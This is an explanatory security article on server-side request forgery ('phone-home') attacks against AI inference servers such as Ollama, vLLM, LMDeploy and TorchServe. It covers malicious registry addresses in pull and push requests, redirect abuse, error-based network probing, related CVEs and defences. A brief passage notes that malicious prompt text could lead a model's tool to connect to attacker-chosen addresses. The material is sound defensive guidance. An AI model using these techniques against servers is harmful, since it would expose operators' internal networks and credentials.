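# Phone-home attacks on AI model servers: forced downloads from unknown registries, and how to stop them

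## What a phone-home attack on a model server is

In a phone-home attack on an AI model server, an outsider makes the server open a network connection to an address the outsider chooses. The targets are *inference servers*, programs such as Ollama and vLLM that load a trained model and answer requests to run it. Some of these programs also download models on request, and the attacker exploits this feature by specifying where to download from. The attacker needs no password if the server doesn't require one, and the attack can succeed without installing anything.

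In spring 2026, the security firm Zenity was running *honeypots* (decoy servers that record attacks) that imitated Ollama. Zenity Labs' *Threat Actors Are Using Ollama's Model Downloader as a Server-Side Weapon* reports that strangers sent these servers requests to download a model. In place of a model's name, the strangers gave a web address on a throwaway domain. They also switched on an option that lets Ollama use an unencrypted connection and skip the usual certificate check.

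A real Ollama server treats such a request like any other download. It extracts the host from the model's name, connects to it and requests the model. In this case the host doesn't have the model, so the download fails and the server keeps running normally. But the host has logged the connection, so its owner now knows that a single outside request can direct this server's outbound connections.

### Why the software accepts an address at all

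A *model registry* is a network service that stores models and serves them by name. To *pull* a model is to download it from a registry, and to *push* one is to upload it. These terms come from software containers, where the Open Container Initiative's *OCI Distribution Spec* defines them in much the same way.

A pull begins with a small file, the *manifest*, which lists the parts of the model. The manifest identifies each part by its *digest*, a cryptographic hash of that exact file. peryx's *OCI*, the documentation of a registry program, describes the container version, in which each part's address is the SHA-256 hash of its bytes. If a single byte changes, so does the digest, and the client can tell that it has received the wrong file. This check can't show whether the registry is honest, because an attacker who runs the registry writes both the manifest and the files and can make them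 match.

The name in a pull is the *model reference*. For containers, as ORAS's *Understanding References in the Open Container Initiative (OCI) Standard* explains, a full reference consists of a registry, a repository, and a tag or digest. Ollama's references are similar, but most people leave out the registry. Someone who asks for "gemma3" gets it from Ollama's own registry. NCC Group noted in *Technical Advisory Ollama DNS Rebinding Attack CVE-2024-28224* that a full web address also works in that position, and guessed that the feature exists so that people can share models through other registries. That seems right, and it is partly why the problem is awkward to fix, because a company with its own registry needs Ollama to accept an address other than the default.

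The pull call requires a model name and accepts an option for insecure connections, according to Ollama's official documentation, *Pull a model*. The specification defines no login. Push also takes a caller-supplied name, and Zenity's honeypots received push requests of the same kind.

### How the attacker finds out that it worked

The *callback* is the connection or name lookup that reaches the attacker and shows that the server acted on the request. Attackers could collect callbacks with a method security testers already used in *OAST* (out-of-band application security testing), which looks for flaws that leave no visible trace in a program's replies. In the commercial tool that PortSwigger's *Burp Collaborator* describes, the tester's software puts a subdomain of a recording server into a request, sends the request to the target, and then polls the recording server to see whether anything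 has contacted it. ProjectDiscovery's *Interactsh Overview* describes a free equivalent with public recording servers.

These tools generate a new address for each test. Someone who sends the same request to ten thousand servers can give each one its own subdomain, then tell from a single log entry which server responded.

Interactsh records both domain name system (DNS) lookups and web requests, and defenders should distinguish between them. Before a server can connect to a named host, it has to look up the host's numeric address through DNS. That lookup often goes through the organisation's own name servers, and it may get out even if a firewall blocks the connection that would have followed. An attacker who sees only a lookup can conclude that the server processed the name, but not that it can reach the internet.

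### The formal name and the nickname

Security people classify this attack as *server-side request forgery*, or *SSRF*, in which an attacker makes a server send a network request to a destination the attacker chose. MITRE's standard catalogue of software weaknesses lists SSRF as *CWE-918* and describes it as fetching a supplied address without sufficiently ensuring that the request goes where it should. The entry lists three kinds of technology where the weakness occurs and marks only AI and machine learning as "often prevalent".

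Phoning home is the form of SSRF that targets an outside party. The attack pattern that GCVE's *CWE-918* links to SSRF can also target the server itself or other services on its internal network. A phone-home request is a natural first step because the attacker can watch an outside address, and a server that connects to it may also connect to internal machines that the attacker cannot reach directly.

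The nickname "phone-home" comes from GreyNoise, a company that studies internet scanning. Its January 2026 report on attacks against its Ollama honeypots included a section headed "Forcing your servers to phone home". The section described a months-long campaign in which somebody put malicious registry addresses into Ollama pulls and used OAST addresses to collect the callbacks. The same campaign also targeted an unrelated text-messaging feature, so the label never applied only to model servers. TechRadar's *Hackers are going after top LLM services by cracking misconfigured proxies* brought the phrase to a wider audience, and Zenity used it again a few months later.

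"Phone home" describes what the server does and doesn't identify who is behind it. GreyNoise thought the people behind the activity it saw were probably security researchers or bug bounty hunters, though ones pushing the limits of what that work allows. For checking a product against a vulnerability database, "SSRF" is a more useful search term than "phone home". MITRE's entry lists "SSRF" and "XSPA" (short for "cross site port attack") as alternative names and does not mention phoning home.

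### Three conditions

Traffic entering a server's network is *ingress*, and traffic leaving it is *egress*. The attack needs some of each, with a choice by the software in between:

1. The attacker can get a request to the server. Access control removes this condition.
2. The server takes the destination from that request. An *allow-list* of registries, meaning a list of permitted sources with everything else refused, removes this one.
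3. The network permits the outgoing connection. Egress filtering removes this one, most thoroughly under *default deny*, a rule that blocks every connection the operator has not expressly permitted.

If any one of them is fully absent, the attacker gets no connection. In practice, each tends to be only partly absent, so all three are worth working on.

According to Ollama's *FAQ*, the program listens by default on 127.0.0.1, an address that only the same machine can reach, so strangers on the internet can't connect to a fresh installation on a laptop. That changes when someone who wants to use the model from another computer sets Ollama to listen on every network interface, which Zenity calls extremely common. In *Ollama 18.1 and previous Server-Side Request Forgery*, the researcher davidrochester (2026) reported that Ollama's Docker containers accept network connections and run with full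 administrator rights by default. In *CVE-2026-5530*, its notice on the flaw davidrochester found, the Linux vendor Red Hat accordingly advises operators to limit inbound connections to Ollama's port.

An attacker may still be able to reach a server that listens only locally. NCC Group's advisory concerned DNS rebinding, a trick in which a malicious web page gets a visitor's browser to send requests to a program on the visitor's machine, so the requests come from the machine itself. Other servers have to accept requests from strangers because they serve the public. Their operators can restrict which functions outsiders may call, but cannot remove the first condition altogether.

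The second condition is the most likely to mislead people who rely on updates. Zenity wrote that CVE-2026-5530 had no vendor patch, but HOL's *CVE-2026-85180 lets Ollama model pulls reach internal hosts* reports that Ollama has since added a check for that flaw. It also reports that version 0.34.2 fixed a related flaw, which OSV's *CVE-2026-85180* (2026) had recorded in early September. Operators should install the update, but both fixes only check redirects, such as the case in davidrochester's report where a hostile registry answers a pull by sending the server to an internal address. They don't restrict which registry the caller can name. Based on the published descriptions, a fully updated Ollama server that accepts pulls from strangers would still connect to a stranger's registry, and the stranger would still get a callback. HOL recommends upgrading and also warns against letting untrusted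 users submit arbitrary model references.

An allow-list closes that gap, and MITRE notes that it can sit in the application's code or in a firewall. The two placements protect against somewhat different things. A list that checks only the name in the request cannot stop the server from following an approved registry's redirect to an unapproved address. This is presumably why HOL says that an allow-list of registries reduces exposure but does not replace egress filtering.

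Ollama normally pulls its models from the internet, so operators have an ordinary reason to leave outbound connections open, and often nobody restricts them later. One remedy is a *mirror*, an internal registry that holds approved copies of outside models. With a mirror, the inference server doesn't need to reach the public internet for its models. Sysdig's *CVE-2026-33626* (2026), an account of an attack on a different inference server, recommends allowing outbound connections only to where the models are stored and where the logs are sent.

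### Two meanings of "image"

The attack that Sysdig recorded went through a picture and involved no pull. Advisories about model servers use the word "image" in two unrelated senses, which causes some confusion here.

In the first sense, an image is a container image, which Docker's *What is an image?* defines as a standardised package of the files, binaries, libraries and configuration that a container needs to run. Ollama's makers distribute Ollama as a container image, among other forms. Model registries borrowed much of their vocabulary from container registries, so the terms "manifest", "digest" and "layer" are used for both. However, an operator pulls the Ollama container image to install the server, while the attack in Zenity's case involves a caller who tells a running server to pull a model.

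In the other sense, an image is a picture. A multimodal model accepts pictures along with text, and many servers let the user supply a picture as a web address in the chat message, which the server then fetches. LMDeploy, an inference server from Shanghai AI Laboratory, fetched these addresses without checking where they led. In April 2026 an attacker sent Sysdig's honeypot chat requests that gave internal network addresses as the picture addresses and, in one request, a subdomain at a public OAST service. Sysdig says that request would have produced a callback from a real server with unrestricted egress.

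The LMDeploy case meets the same three conditions as Ollama's, but some of the defences that work for Ollama don't work here. An allow-list of model registries doesn't help because no registry is involved. Blocking the download function doesn't help either, because the address arrives in an ordinary chat request, the one kind of request a public chatbot has to accept. The second condition needs a separate fix, which LMDeploy added in version 0.12.3 by checking each address before fetching it. Egress filtering works against both routes, even if the defender doesn't know which one the attacker used.

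### Events that look similar

Inference servers make outgoing connections for several reasons, and a defender who finds an unfamiliar connection in a log has to work out why the server made it. A good first step is to find out who chose the destination.

When an authorized user chooses to pull a model that turns out to be harmful, no outsider has given the server an order. A login requirement would not have helped, because the user would have logged in. This situation can still overlap with a phone-home attack. davidrochester's report covers a user or application that pulls from a malicious registry in good faith, and the registry can use the same redirect trick against them as against a server under a stranger's control. An allow-list of registries protects in both situations. In the phone-home case, though, the attacker may only want the server to connect and have no interest in delivering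 a model.

The older meaning of "phoning home" is telemetry, in which software reports to its maker at an address the maker built into the program. According to Ollama's FAQ, the macOS and Windows versions download updates automatically, and the company collects basic account information and limited usage metadata, but not prompts or answers. Some people object to this traffic, and Ollama provides a setting that turns off its cloud features. A connection to the maker's servers does not indicate that a stranger has sent a request. A strict egress rule will also block telemetry and update traffic, so an operator who wants automatic updates will have to allow them explicitly.

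Malware contacting its controller can look much more alarming in a log than a phone-home callback, and it is usually more serious. Akamai analysed a program that attackers had deployed against Ollama endpoints, which joined a peer-to-peer network and hid its cryptocurrency-mining traffic there. In such cases the attacker's code is already running on the machine and chooses where to connect. In a phone-home attack, the inference server runs its own unmodified code and uses a function its developers deliberately included. For the malware, Akamai advises capturing the infected machine's memory, which may still hold the encryption keys and list of peers. After a callback alone, there may be no foreign program to find, and the urgent job is to close the route and check whether the same caller sent another request.

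## Following a pull request to the outbound connection

To pull a model, Ollama works out which registry to use, requests a manifest from it, downloads the parts the manifest lists, then checks and stores them. A phone-home request goes through the same steps until it fails.

### From the API call to a destination

The request arrives at /api/pull, by default on port 11434. Ollama passes it to a function called PullHandler, according to cyyeh's *Source Map*, an annotated guide to version 0.20.0 of the code. The request fields in Ollama's specification include the model's name, the option for insecure connections, and "stream", which determines whether the caller gets progress updates or one response at the end. The name field is "model" in the specification but "name" in the requests Zenity Labs recorded, so a filter has to check both.

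So far the attacker has learned only that the API responds to unauthenticated requests. A firewall or a login in front of Ollama would have stopped the request here, before the server made any outbound connection.

Ollama then splits the model reference into parts. In the source code of version 0.5.13, it takes anything before "://" as the scheme, meaning the protocol to use, and splits the rest at the slashes. Three pieces become the registry, namespace and model, two become the namespace and model, and a single piece is the model alone. It then splits the model's name at the colon to get the tag. If a part is missing, Ollama uses a default, which is https for the scheme, registry.ollama.ai for the registry, "library" for the namespace and "latest" for the tag.

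A reference such as "registry.example:5000/team/gemma3:4b" therefore leads to port 5000 on registry.example. The code copies "registry.example:5000" into the web address without separating the port from the host, so the caller can choose any port as well as any host. cyyeh's guide gives the same format and defaults for version 0.20.0.

Ollama treats the first piece as a host only if two more follow it. Given "registry.example/gemma3", it would look on its own registry for a namespace called registry.example. This may partly explain why every address in Zenity's honeypot data had the word "rogue" between the host and a token, since something had to fill the namespace position. Zenity suggests that the word points to shared tooling or helped the attacker match callbacks to targets.

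The code that does this splitting has no list of permitted registries and does not check for private addresses. An allow-list here would stop the request before the server looked up the name.

### The insecure option

According to Zenity, the "insecure" option lets Ollama use plain HTTP and turns off TLS verification. TLS is the encryption behind https, and verification checks that a trusted authority issued the server's certificate for that host. Ollama's source code also defines the error "insecure protocol http", which a caller presumably gets for an http address without the option.

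The option is meant for developers. The manual page *Pull, show and delete models* for rollama, an R package for using Ollama, tells users to set it only when pulling from their own library during development. A Chinese translation of Ollama's API documentation, hosted by Apifox, gives the same advice.

The option lets an attacker record the whole request with a simple listener that has no certificate. It also helps the attacker target internal services, because many of them use plain HTTP or certificates that no public authority issued.

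Blocking the option would not prevent callbacks, because an attacker can give an https address instead. The server has to look up the host and connect to it before it can check the certificate. If the certificate is valid, the full request goes through.

The option is more useful as a warning sign. On a server that only uses Ollama's public registry, a web address in the name field together with "insecure" would be a good reason for an alert. Zenity writes that this combination should not occur in legitimate pulls, which is a little too strong, since a developer with a private HTTP registry might send it.

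### Name lookup, manifest and registry login

If the reference contains a host name, the server looks it up through DNS. A numeric address needs no lookup, so DNS filtering has no effect on it. The server then connects and requests the manifest. Ollama follows the container convention, in which the request path includes the namespace, model and tag, all written by the attacker. By putting a unique token in any of them, the attacker can identify the target even when using the same host name for every target.

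The attacker's log also records the address the connection came from. This can differ from the address that received the original request, for example if the server sits behind a proxy, so the attacker may learn something about the organisation's network layout. An egress filter would have blocked the connection, though the lookup might still have left the network.

Most phone-home pulls probably end at the manifest request, because a recording server has no manifest to return. If that request fails, the whole pull stops early, according to a reply in the Hugging Face forum thread *Error when trying to dowload a model in Ollama*.

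A registry can also respond by requiring a login. Its reply includes a header with a "realm", the address of a service that issues access tokens, and Ollama requests a token there. A hostile registry can therefore send Ollama to a second address that was not in the caller's request. The US National Vulnerability Database's *CVE-2025-51471 Detail* describes how a malicious realm let attackers steal authentication tokens from Ollama 0.6.7. The Go Vulnerability Database's *Ollama vulnerable to Cross-Domain Token Exposure in github.com/ollama/ollama* (2025) lists all versions as affected, with no known fix.

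A malformed login header from a registry can also crash Ollama, according to two March 2026 reports listed on the bug bounty site huntr. An allow-list of registries would keep the server from contacting the hostile registry in all these cases. If an attacker compromised an approved registry, only an egress filter or a check on the realm's address would stop the second connection.

### Downloading and storing the parts

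When the registry returns a manifest, Ollama requests each part by its digest, and the registry often answers with a redirect. Bump.sh's *Retrieve blob*, which documents Docker's registry interface, states that the reply may be a temporary redirect to a storage location and that clients must follow it. Ollama's own registry works this way. *How to Troubleshoot Slow `ollama pull` Model Downloads* (2026) advises users with slow downloads to check the storage host the redirect leads to, since the registry may not be the bottleneck.

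A hostile registry can abuse this step, as davidrochester reported, by redirecting the download to an internal address. Ollama fetches whatever is there and writes it to disk as if it were part of a model. An attacker who controls the registry can therefore use the server to reach machines that only it can access. An allow-list would have prevented the first contact with the registry, and a check on redirects or an egress filter that also covers internal addresses would have stopped the redirected request.

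A burst of connections in a log may come from a single pull. *Make the download and upload tunable by enviromental variables* (Rix, 2026), a July 2026 patch by an AMD engineer, proposed making the download settings adjustable. It shows that Ollama by default aims to split each file into 16 pieces of between 100 MB and 1,000 MB, based on the size that the remote server reports. Ollama may also retry failed requests. HOL notes that the person who reported the later redirect flaw saw such retries repeatedly reach an internal machine.

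The server sends the caller status messages as the pull progresses. Apifox's copy of the documentation lists them in order: "pulling manifest", a download message for each part, "verifying sha256 digest", "writing manifest", "removing any unused layers" and "success". An attacker who sees "pulling manifest" and then an error knows roughly where the pull stopped.

The server checks the digest after downloading the file, so a failed check may discard the file but cannot prevent the outbound connection, including a request to an internal page. davidrochester reports that the attacker can retrieve the captured data by pushing the model back out, but doesn't explain how the data survives this check. To write a matching digest into the manifest, the attacker would have to know the content of the internal page in advance.

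Ollama also checks the form of a digest before using it in a file name. Version 0.5.13 accepts only "sha256" followed by 64 hexadecimal characters. Zenity describes an older flaw, CVE-2024-37032, in which Ollama lacked such a check, so a hostile manifest could make it write files outside the model folder.

Ollama stores the parts under their digests and the manifest under a path built from the host, namespace, model and tag. A completed pull from an unknown registry should therefore leave that registry's name on disk. A pull that failed at the manifest stage doesn't leave the name, so the operator has to rely on logs.

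### Error messages as a probing tool

An attacker can put an internal address in the model reference, with no hostile registry involved. The server tries to fetch a manifest from that address, and the caller gets an error. Zenity estimates that an attacker could use the differences between these errors to map a network from the outside. Its report names four kinds of error, which would normally point to the following:

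| Error | Likely meaning |
|---|---|
| Connection refused | The machine is running, but nothing accepts connections on that port |
| Timeout | No machine uses the address, or a firewall silently drops the traffic |
| TLS failure | A service is listening, but it doesn't use encryption or its certificate failed the check |
| Unreadable manifest | A web service answered with something other than a manifest |

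The attacker could build a list of live machines and services by trying one address and port after another. The "insecure" option would help, because more internal web services would then return a page.

Zenity did not observe anyone doing this. Some evidence suggests that Ollama's errors carry enough detail for it. The user in the Hugging Face thread received the remote server's status code, 429 (too many requests), and the troubleshooting guide for slow downloads mentions errors such as "TLS handshake timeout". Both came from ordinary downloads over the public internet. *ollama 0.6.4* (sud0, 2025), a public exploit entry, is more relevant because it includes a script for checking ports through Ollama 0.6.4 and earlier, although the script used the call for creating models instead of the one for pulling them. Red Hat's notice on CVE-2026-5530 also mentions port scanning, but as a general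 consequence of SSRF rather than as the result of a test on Ollama.

This kind of probing needs no callback, because the attacker reads the result in the reply to their own request. A firewall that blocks the server from the internet but leaves the internal network open would not prevent it. An operator could put a proxy in front of Ollama that replaces every error with the same message, but an attacker could still tell some errors apart by timing the replies, because a refused connection usually fails much faster than a timeout.

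### Push requests

The upload call, /api/push, has the same weakness. Ollama's *Push model* lists the same option for insecure connections. Zenity found that Ollama reads the host from the model name, just as it does for a pull, and noted that no CVE covers SSRF through push.

Ollama's own library requires users to register and add a public key before they can upload a model, according to *Push or upload a model to a model library*, the manual page of another R package. But the receiving registry sets that requirement, so an attacker who runs the registry can accept any upload.

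A push may be harder to use for a simple callback because the server can only upload a model it has. A push with an invented name probably fails before the server connects to anything. An attacker with access to the rest of the API could get around this by first creating or copying a model under a suitable name. threatroad's *Bleeding Llama* describes a similar attack that uses push to send stolen memory to the attacker's registry.

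In March 2026, someone reported to huntr that Ollama also follows a hostile redirect during uploads, and the site lists that report as pending. Operators who restrict /api/pull should apply the same rules to /api/push.

### The record of CVE-2026-5530

davidrochester submitted the redirect flaw to VulDB, a vulnerability database, on 18 March 2026, and wrote that they had contacted Ollama and were waiting for an answer. VulDB published it 17 days later. VulDB's *Ollama up to 18.1* (2026) states that the vendor "did not respond in any way". It lists no countermeasure and suggests switching to another product.

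The version number in that title is a mistake. The heading of the original submission gave "18.1", but according to its text, davidrochester confirmed the flaw on 0.13.5 and on 0.18.1, which was then the latest release. VulDB copied the heading, and Red Hat's *CVE-2026-5530 ollama* (2026) repeated the mistake the next day. The security company Tenable gives 0.18.1 in its copy of the record, last updated in July.

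This can mislead a vulnerability scanner. Ollama's releases in November 2026 were still numbered 0.40.x, so a scanner that checks for versions "up to 18.1" would flag every release so far. A scanner that checks for versions "up to 0.18.1" would pass every later release, even though 0.18.1 was only the newest version available for testing. According to davidrochester, the vulnerable code was unchanged in the development branch at the time.

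VulDB and Red Hat both rate the flaw 6.3 out of 10, or medium, under version 3.1 of the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). They assume that the attacker already has low-level privileges, which is questionable because Ollama's pull call requires no login. CVSS adds a score for impact, here about 3.4, to a score for how easily someone can exploit the flaw, here about 2.8, and rounds the total up. If the attacker needs no privileges, the second score rises to about 3.9 and the total to 7.3, or high. The published score suits a server behind a login, but 7.3 is the better figure for an exposed server without one.

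A similar flaw, CVE-2026-85180, received a much higher severity score. VulnCheck's *Ollama 0.30.0 through 0.33.2 SSRF* describes how separate download code for tensors (the arrays of numbers that make up a model) follows the same kind of redirect. VulnCheck scores this flaw 8.7 under CVSS version 4, while Tenable shows 5.3 for CVE-2026-5530 under the same version. The score breakdown in NixOS's copy of the VulnCheck advisory shows that VulnCheck assumed an attacker would need no privileges and that the risk to confidential data was high. Much of the gap therefore reflects different judgements by the scorers, and the lower score does not mean that CVE-2026-5530 is mild.

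It is unclear whether Ollama has fixed CVE-2026-5530. HOL reports that a fix added a redirect check to the ordinary download code, which follows redirects on the same host and stops at the first different one. But Ollama cannot refuse every redirect to another host, because its own registry uses them for normal downloads. davidrochester's report suggests that Ollama takes the download address from the redirect, so it may stop at a new host only to collect that address. An error message in Rix's patch, about exceeding ten redirects "for directURL", fits this reading. If it is right, the supposed fix is part of the normal download process and does not protect internal addresses.

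The release notes don't show whether Ollama has fixed the flaw. Releasebot's *Ollama Release Notes* (2026) mentions neither the CVE nor any limit on registries in its entries from 29 October to 21 November. Ollama may still have fixed it without saying so. According to threatroad, it did this before with the memory-leak flaw, which it fixed in version 0.17.1 without mentioning it in the changelog. Tenable's copy of the record links to a repository called "ollama-silent-patches" but names no fixed version. It is safer for operators to assume that the flaw is still open unless a test on their own version shows otherwise.

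A test for CVE-2026-5530 has to use a redirect, because the flaw that davidrochester reported occurs when the registry redirects the server elsewhere. Zenity treats a callback as confirmation that a server is affected, but a callback shows only that the server contacts a host named by the caller.

### A flaw or an intended feature?

People disagree about whether the fault lies with Ollama, for contacting any host a caller names, or with operators who expose it to strangers.

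Those who see this as an intended feature can point to its everyday use. Hugging Face, the largest public site for sharing models, provides Ollama commands that include its host name, as a user describes in the forum thread *500 Internal Server Error with Ollama*. The advice on the "insecure" option also assumes that some developers run their own registries. By default, Ollama accepts connections only from the local machine, where the caller is normally the owner. MITRE's definition of SSRF concerns requests that may not go to the expected destination, but an ordinary pull goes where the caller asked. On this view, a stranger who can call /api/pull could also delete models or use up the graphics processor, so the operator's real mistake was giving the stranger access to the server.

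The first reason to call it a flaw is that Ollama's local API has no login, so it can't distinguish its owner's choice of destination from a stranger's. The Go project's package site, pkg.go.dev (2026), lists missing authentication for model management in Ollama as a vulnerability in its own right. The documentation also gives operators little warning, because Ollama's *API* describes model names as a model and tag with an optional namespace, and doesn't mention in that description that the name can include a host. Researchers also keep reporting the behaviour. huntr's list includes three reports from January 2026 about SSRF through pulls, all marked as duplicates. This means somebody had reported the problem earlier, but it doesn't show whether Ollama's developers accept it as a flaw.

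Contacting a registry that an authorised user has named is a legitimate feature, and removing it would break Hugging Face downloads and private registries. It becomes dangerous when strangers can use it, which is partly the operator's responsibility and partly a result of shipping an API with no login. Following a registry's redirect to an internal address is a flaw even on a well-run server, because the user agreed to contact the registry, not the organisation's own database. Ollama seems to accept this, at least for tensor downloads, since HOL found that version 0.34.2 checks where their redirects lead.

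## Listing every way a model server fetches from outside

Ollama's pull is one of several features that let an outsider choose where a model server connects. Blocking it may leave others open, such as the image URLs that an attacker tried against LMDeploy. Before deciding what to restrict, an operator should list every *fetch path*, meaning every feature that makes the server or the machines around it download something.

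### The procedure

1. List every program in the deployment and its version, including any inference server that came as part of a larger platform.
2. Search each program's settings and API documentation for fields that take a web address, or a name that the program turns into one.
3. For each field, record who supplies the address, when the fetch happens, which process or machine connects, and what credentials it holds.
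4. Start the deployment in a test environment with empty caches, send it one request of each kind, and log every name lookup and outgoing connection.
5. Add a row for each connection that the list doesn't explain.

The address may come from the software's maker, the operator or a caller. Only a caller's address allows a phone-home attack, but the operator has to know the other fetch paths too before restricting outbound connections. Each row should also show whether the program follows redirects.

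The timing of a fetch affects how easily an operator can stop attackers from exploiting it. Outsiders rarely need to make management calls, and start-up downloads can finish before the server opens to the public. A fetch during ordinary inference, as in the LMDeploy attack, is harder to secure.

Network rules usually apply to a particular container or machine, so a rule on the wrong one won't stop a fetch. For example, Baseten, a company that hosts models, lets customers limit a deployment's outbound traffic to an allow-list, but it documents that requests through its own delivery proxy can reach any destination the proxy serves, even one that isn't on the list.

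The operator should record which credentials the process can read as well as which ones it sends. Sysdig notes that servers for vision models typically run on cloud machines with broad access to stored models and training data. Downloading a picture requires none of that access, but the process doing the download may still have it.

Many inference servers use Hugging Face's software libraries to download models. According to Hugging Face's *Hub Python Library documentation*, the HF_DEBUG setting makes these libraries log every request they send.

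### Management calls that register a model by URL

Some inference servers let an administrator load a new model by giving its web address. One was TorchServe, a server for PyTorch models. In July 2023 the security company Oligo reported a group of flaws in TorchServe, which Oligo named ShellTorch, to the maintainers at Amazon and Meta.

TorchServe took ordinary requests on port 8080 and management calls on port 8081. The default configuration opened the management port on every network interface, with no login. According to Oligo Security's *ShellTorch Explained*, the documentation wrongly stated that only the same machine could reach this port. The container's start-up script made the exposure harder to notice because it always printed the local-only address.

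A management call could make TorchServe download a model or a workflow, a file that chains several models together. The developers intended this feature mainly for models in Amazon's S3 storage. Operators could restrict the addresses with a setting called allowed_urls, but by default TorchServe accepted any address, a flaw tracked as CVE-2023-43654. The documentation listed the setting under performance tuning, where someone looking for security settings could easily miss it.

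A successful download was enough to take over the server, because a TorchServe model includes Python code that the server runs.

Version 0.8.2, released in August 2023, added a warning about the default, but Oligo wrote that the flaw remained unless the operator set allowed_urls. The project's advisory, which OSV's *PYSEC-2026-553* reproduces, lists only versions 0.1.0 to 0.8.1 as affected and makes the user responsible for the setting. A vulnerability scanner that relies on this range would pass a 0.8.2 server that still accepts any address.

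The allow-list also had a flaw, CVE-2024-35198. Corgea's *TorchServe vulnerable to bypass of allowed_urls configuration* explains that TorchServe would still download a file if its address contained characters such as "..". The download alone would have been enough for a callback, but an attacker could also load the file afterwards by its local name, which avoided the check because it needed no address. Version 0.11.0 fixed the flaw.

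According to PyTorch's project page, TorchServe now requires an access token and disables model control through the API by default, but the project is no longer maintained and no security patches are planned. Ecosyste.ms, which collects data on open-source projects, already listed the code repository as archived in August 2025. Anyone still running TorchServe should plan to replace it and, in the meantime, check how they start it, because the page's quick-start commands for language models all turn off the token requirement.

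Some operators may have TorchServe without having chosen it, since Oligo's list of affected projects includes the machine-learning platforms KServe, Kubeflow and MLflow. The procedure therefore starts with the programs inside each platform.

### Inference requests that carry a media address

LMDeploy and vLLM have both had SSRF flaws in how they fetch pictures for chat requests. vLLM has had a series of them, in code that also fetches audio and video.

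vLLM originally fetched media from any host, according to OSV's *GHSA-3f6c-7fw2-ppm4* (2025), the advisory for CVE-2025-6242. The fix was a new option, --allowed-media-domains, which takes an allow-list of hosts. vLLM's *Security*, the project's guide for operators, tells them to set this option and warns what a malicious user could do without it. This implies that an updated server still fetches from any host if nobody has set the option. The guide also suggests turning off redirects with VLLM_MEDIA_URL_ALLOW_REDIRECTS=0.

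Four later advisories describe ways around the allow-list. In CVE-2026-24779, vLLM checked the address with one piece of software and sent the request with another. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2020* (2026) explains that the two interpreted backslashes differently. An attacker could therefore write an address that appeared to name an approved host but led somewhere else.

The fix left the same kind of mismatch in a second download function, which sent its requests with a different library. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-3411* (2026) records this as CVE-2026-25960.

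The other two flaws were in code that did not check the list. vLLM can process a file of requests as a batch. NVD's *CVE-2026-34753 Detail* describes how anyone who controlled that file could make the batch runner fetch any web address. In August 2026, OSV's *CVE-2026-73560* reported that vLLM's code for one model, MiMoV2Omni, fetched pictures and audio without using the protected function. This flaw also let attackers read local files.

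An inventory therefore needs separate rows for chat requests and batch files, and the operator should review it when changing models or software.

LMDeploy's default settings made its first flaw, CVE-2026-33626, easier to exploit. According to OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2607* (2026), with these settings the server listened on every network interface and required no API key. LMDeploy's developers added a check, but it rejects only private and other non-public addresses, so a patched server can still phone home to an attacker's recording server at a public address.

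The check also did not fully protect internal machines. OX Security's *CVE-2026-63764* describes how LMDeploy checked only the first address and not the redirects it followed, so an attacker's public server could send it to an internal one. The researcher George Chen reported this privately in June 2026 and published it in July after getting no answer. The developers merged a fix two days later, but OX found that no release included it yet. OSV's *CVE-2026-63764* (2026), last updated in August, identifies the fix by its code change, 03c3130, and lists no fixed release, so operators should check that their version contains that change.

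These are the versions to look for:

| Flaw | Program | Affected versions | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-6242 | vLLM | 0.5.0 to 0.10.2 | 0.11.0, if the operator sets the allow-list |
| CVE-2026-24779 | vLLM | Before 0.14.1 | 0.14.1 |
| CVE-2026-25960 | vLLM | 0.15.1 and 0.16.0 | 0.17.0 |
| CVE-2026-34753 | vLLM | 0.16.0 to before 0.19.0 | 0.19.0 |
| CVE-2026-73560 | vLLM | Before 0.26.0 | 0.26.0 |
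| CVE-2026-33626 | LMDeploy | Up to 0.12.2 | 0.12.3 |
| CVE-2026-63764 | LMDeploy | Up to 0.14.0 | Code change 03c3130 |

The range of affected versions for CVE-2026-25960 looks too narrow. It starts at 0.15.1, but the attack bypasses a fix released in 0.14.1, so it would be safer to treat the versions in between as affected too.

Of these seven flaws, only CVE-2026-33626 has a first-hand report of exploitation here. Sysdig's honeypot received its first attack 12 hours and 31 minutes after the advisory appeared in GitHub's main database, when no exploit code was public. None of the OSV advisories for vLLM reports an attack. For CVE-2025-6242, GCVE (2025) reproduces an assessment by CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, that lists exploitation as "none". But CISA recorded this ten minutes after the flaw was published, so it doesn't show whether anyone exploited the flaw later.

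An API key may not limit who can supply a media address. According to vLLM's guide, the server's key protects only paths that begin with /v1. Another path, /invocations, runs the same inference functions without a key. If a server exposes /invocations, the inventory should therefore list anyone who can reach the port, not just key holders, as a possible source of addresses.

Tools for the model can also make outside connections. vLLM enables none by default, but an operator can switch on a demonstration web browser and a Python interpreter. The interpreter runs the model's code in a separate Docker container that has no network isolation by default. The model can then choose the address, perhaps because of malicious text in a prompt, and the connection comes from the interpreter's container, not vLLM's.

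### Downloads at start-up

When an inference server starts, it often downloads the model's weights, the numbers the model learned in training. Some deployments also install software packages. The operator normally sets the download address in a start-up command or configuration file, so a stranger can't change it with a chat request. These downloads still belong in the inventory, because a strict rule on outbound connections can block them and stop the server from starting. Baseten allows outbound connections to any host on ports 443 and 80 by default, and tells customers who restrict those connections to allow the hosts needed for start-up downloads.

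Listing those hosts can be hard. Cloudera's *Allowlist of URLs for Model Hub in air-gapped installations* has eleven entries for Hugging Face alone. One of them covers every address under cloudfront.net, a content delivery service that many unrelated companies use. The list also includes an NVIDIA address for telemetry.

The hostnames also change. Hugging Face added download hosts in 2025 while moving to a new storage system, according to the forum thread *Download via Xet*. In July 2026, Hugging Face published an official table of hostnames for firewalls, then removed several older names from it. At least one of those, cas-bridge.xethub.hf.co, is still on Cloudera's list. An operator should use the current official table and note the date.

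Private or restricted models also require a token. PyTorch's project page shows an operator passing a Hugging Face token to a TorchServe container as an environment variable. The token stays there after the download, so an attacker who later runs code in the container could read it.

Two settings in Hugging Face's libraries can avoid the outside connection. HF_HUB_OFFLINE stops calls to Hugging Face's model hub and limits the libraries to files already in the local cache. According to the forum thread *Setting up vLLM in an airgapped environment*, vLLM can then load a cached model by its usual name. HF_ENDPOINT changes the address the libraries download from. The documentation for Pulp, a program for hosting copies of software, uses it in *hf cli integration* to direct containers to an internal mirror.

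Neither setting controls media downloads. A vLLM server in offline mode would presumably still fetch an image from a URL in a chat request, because that download doesn't go through the model hub.

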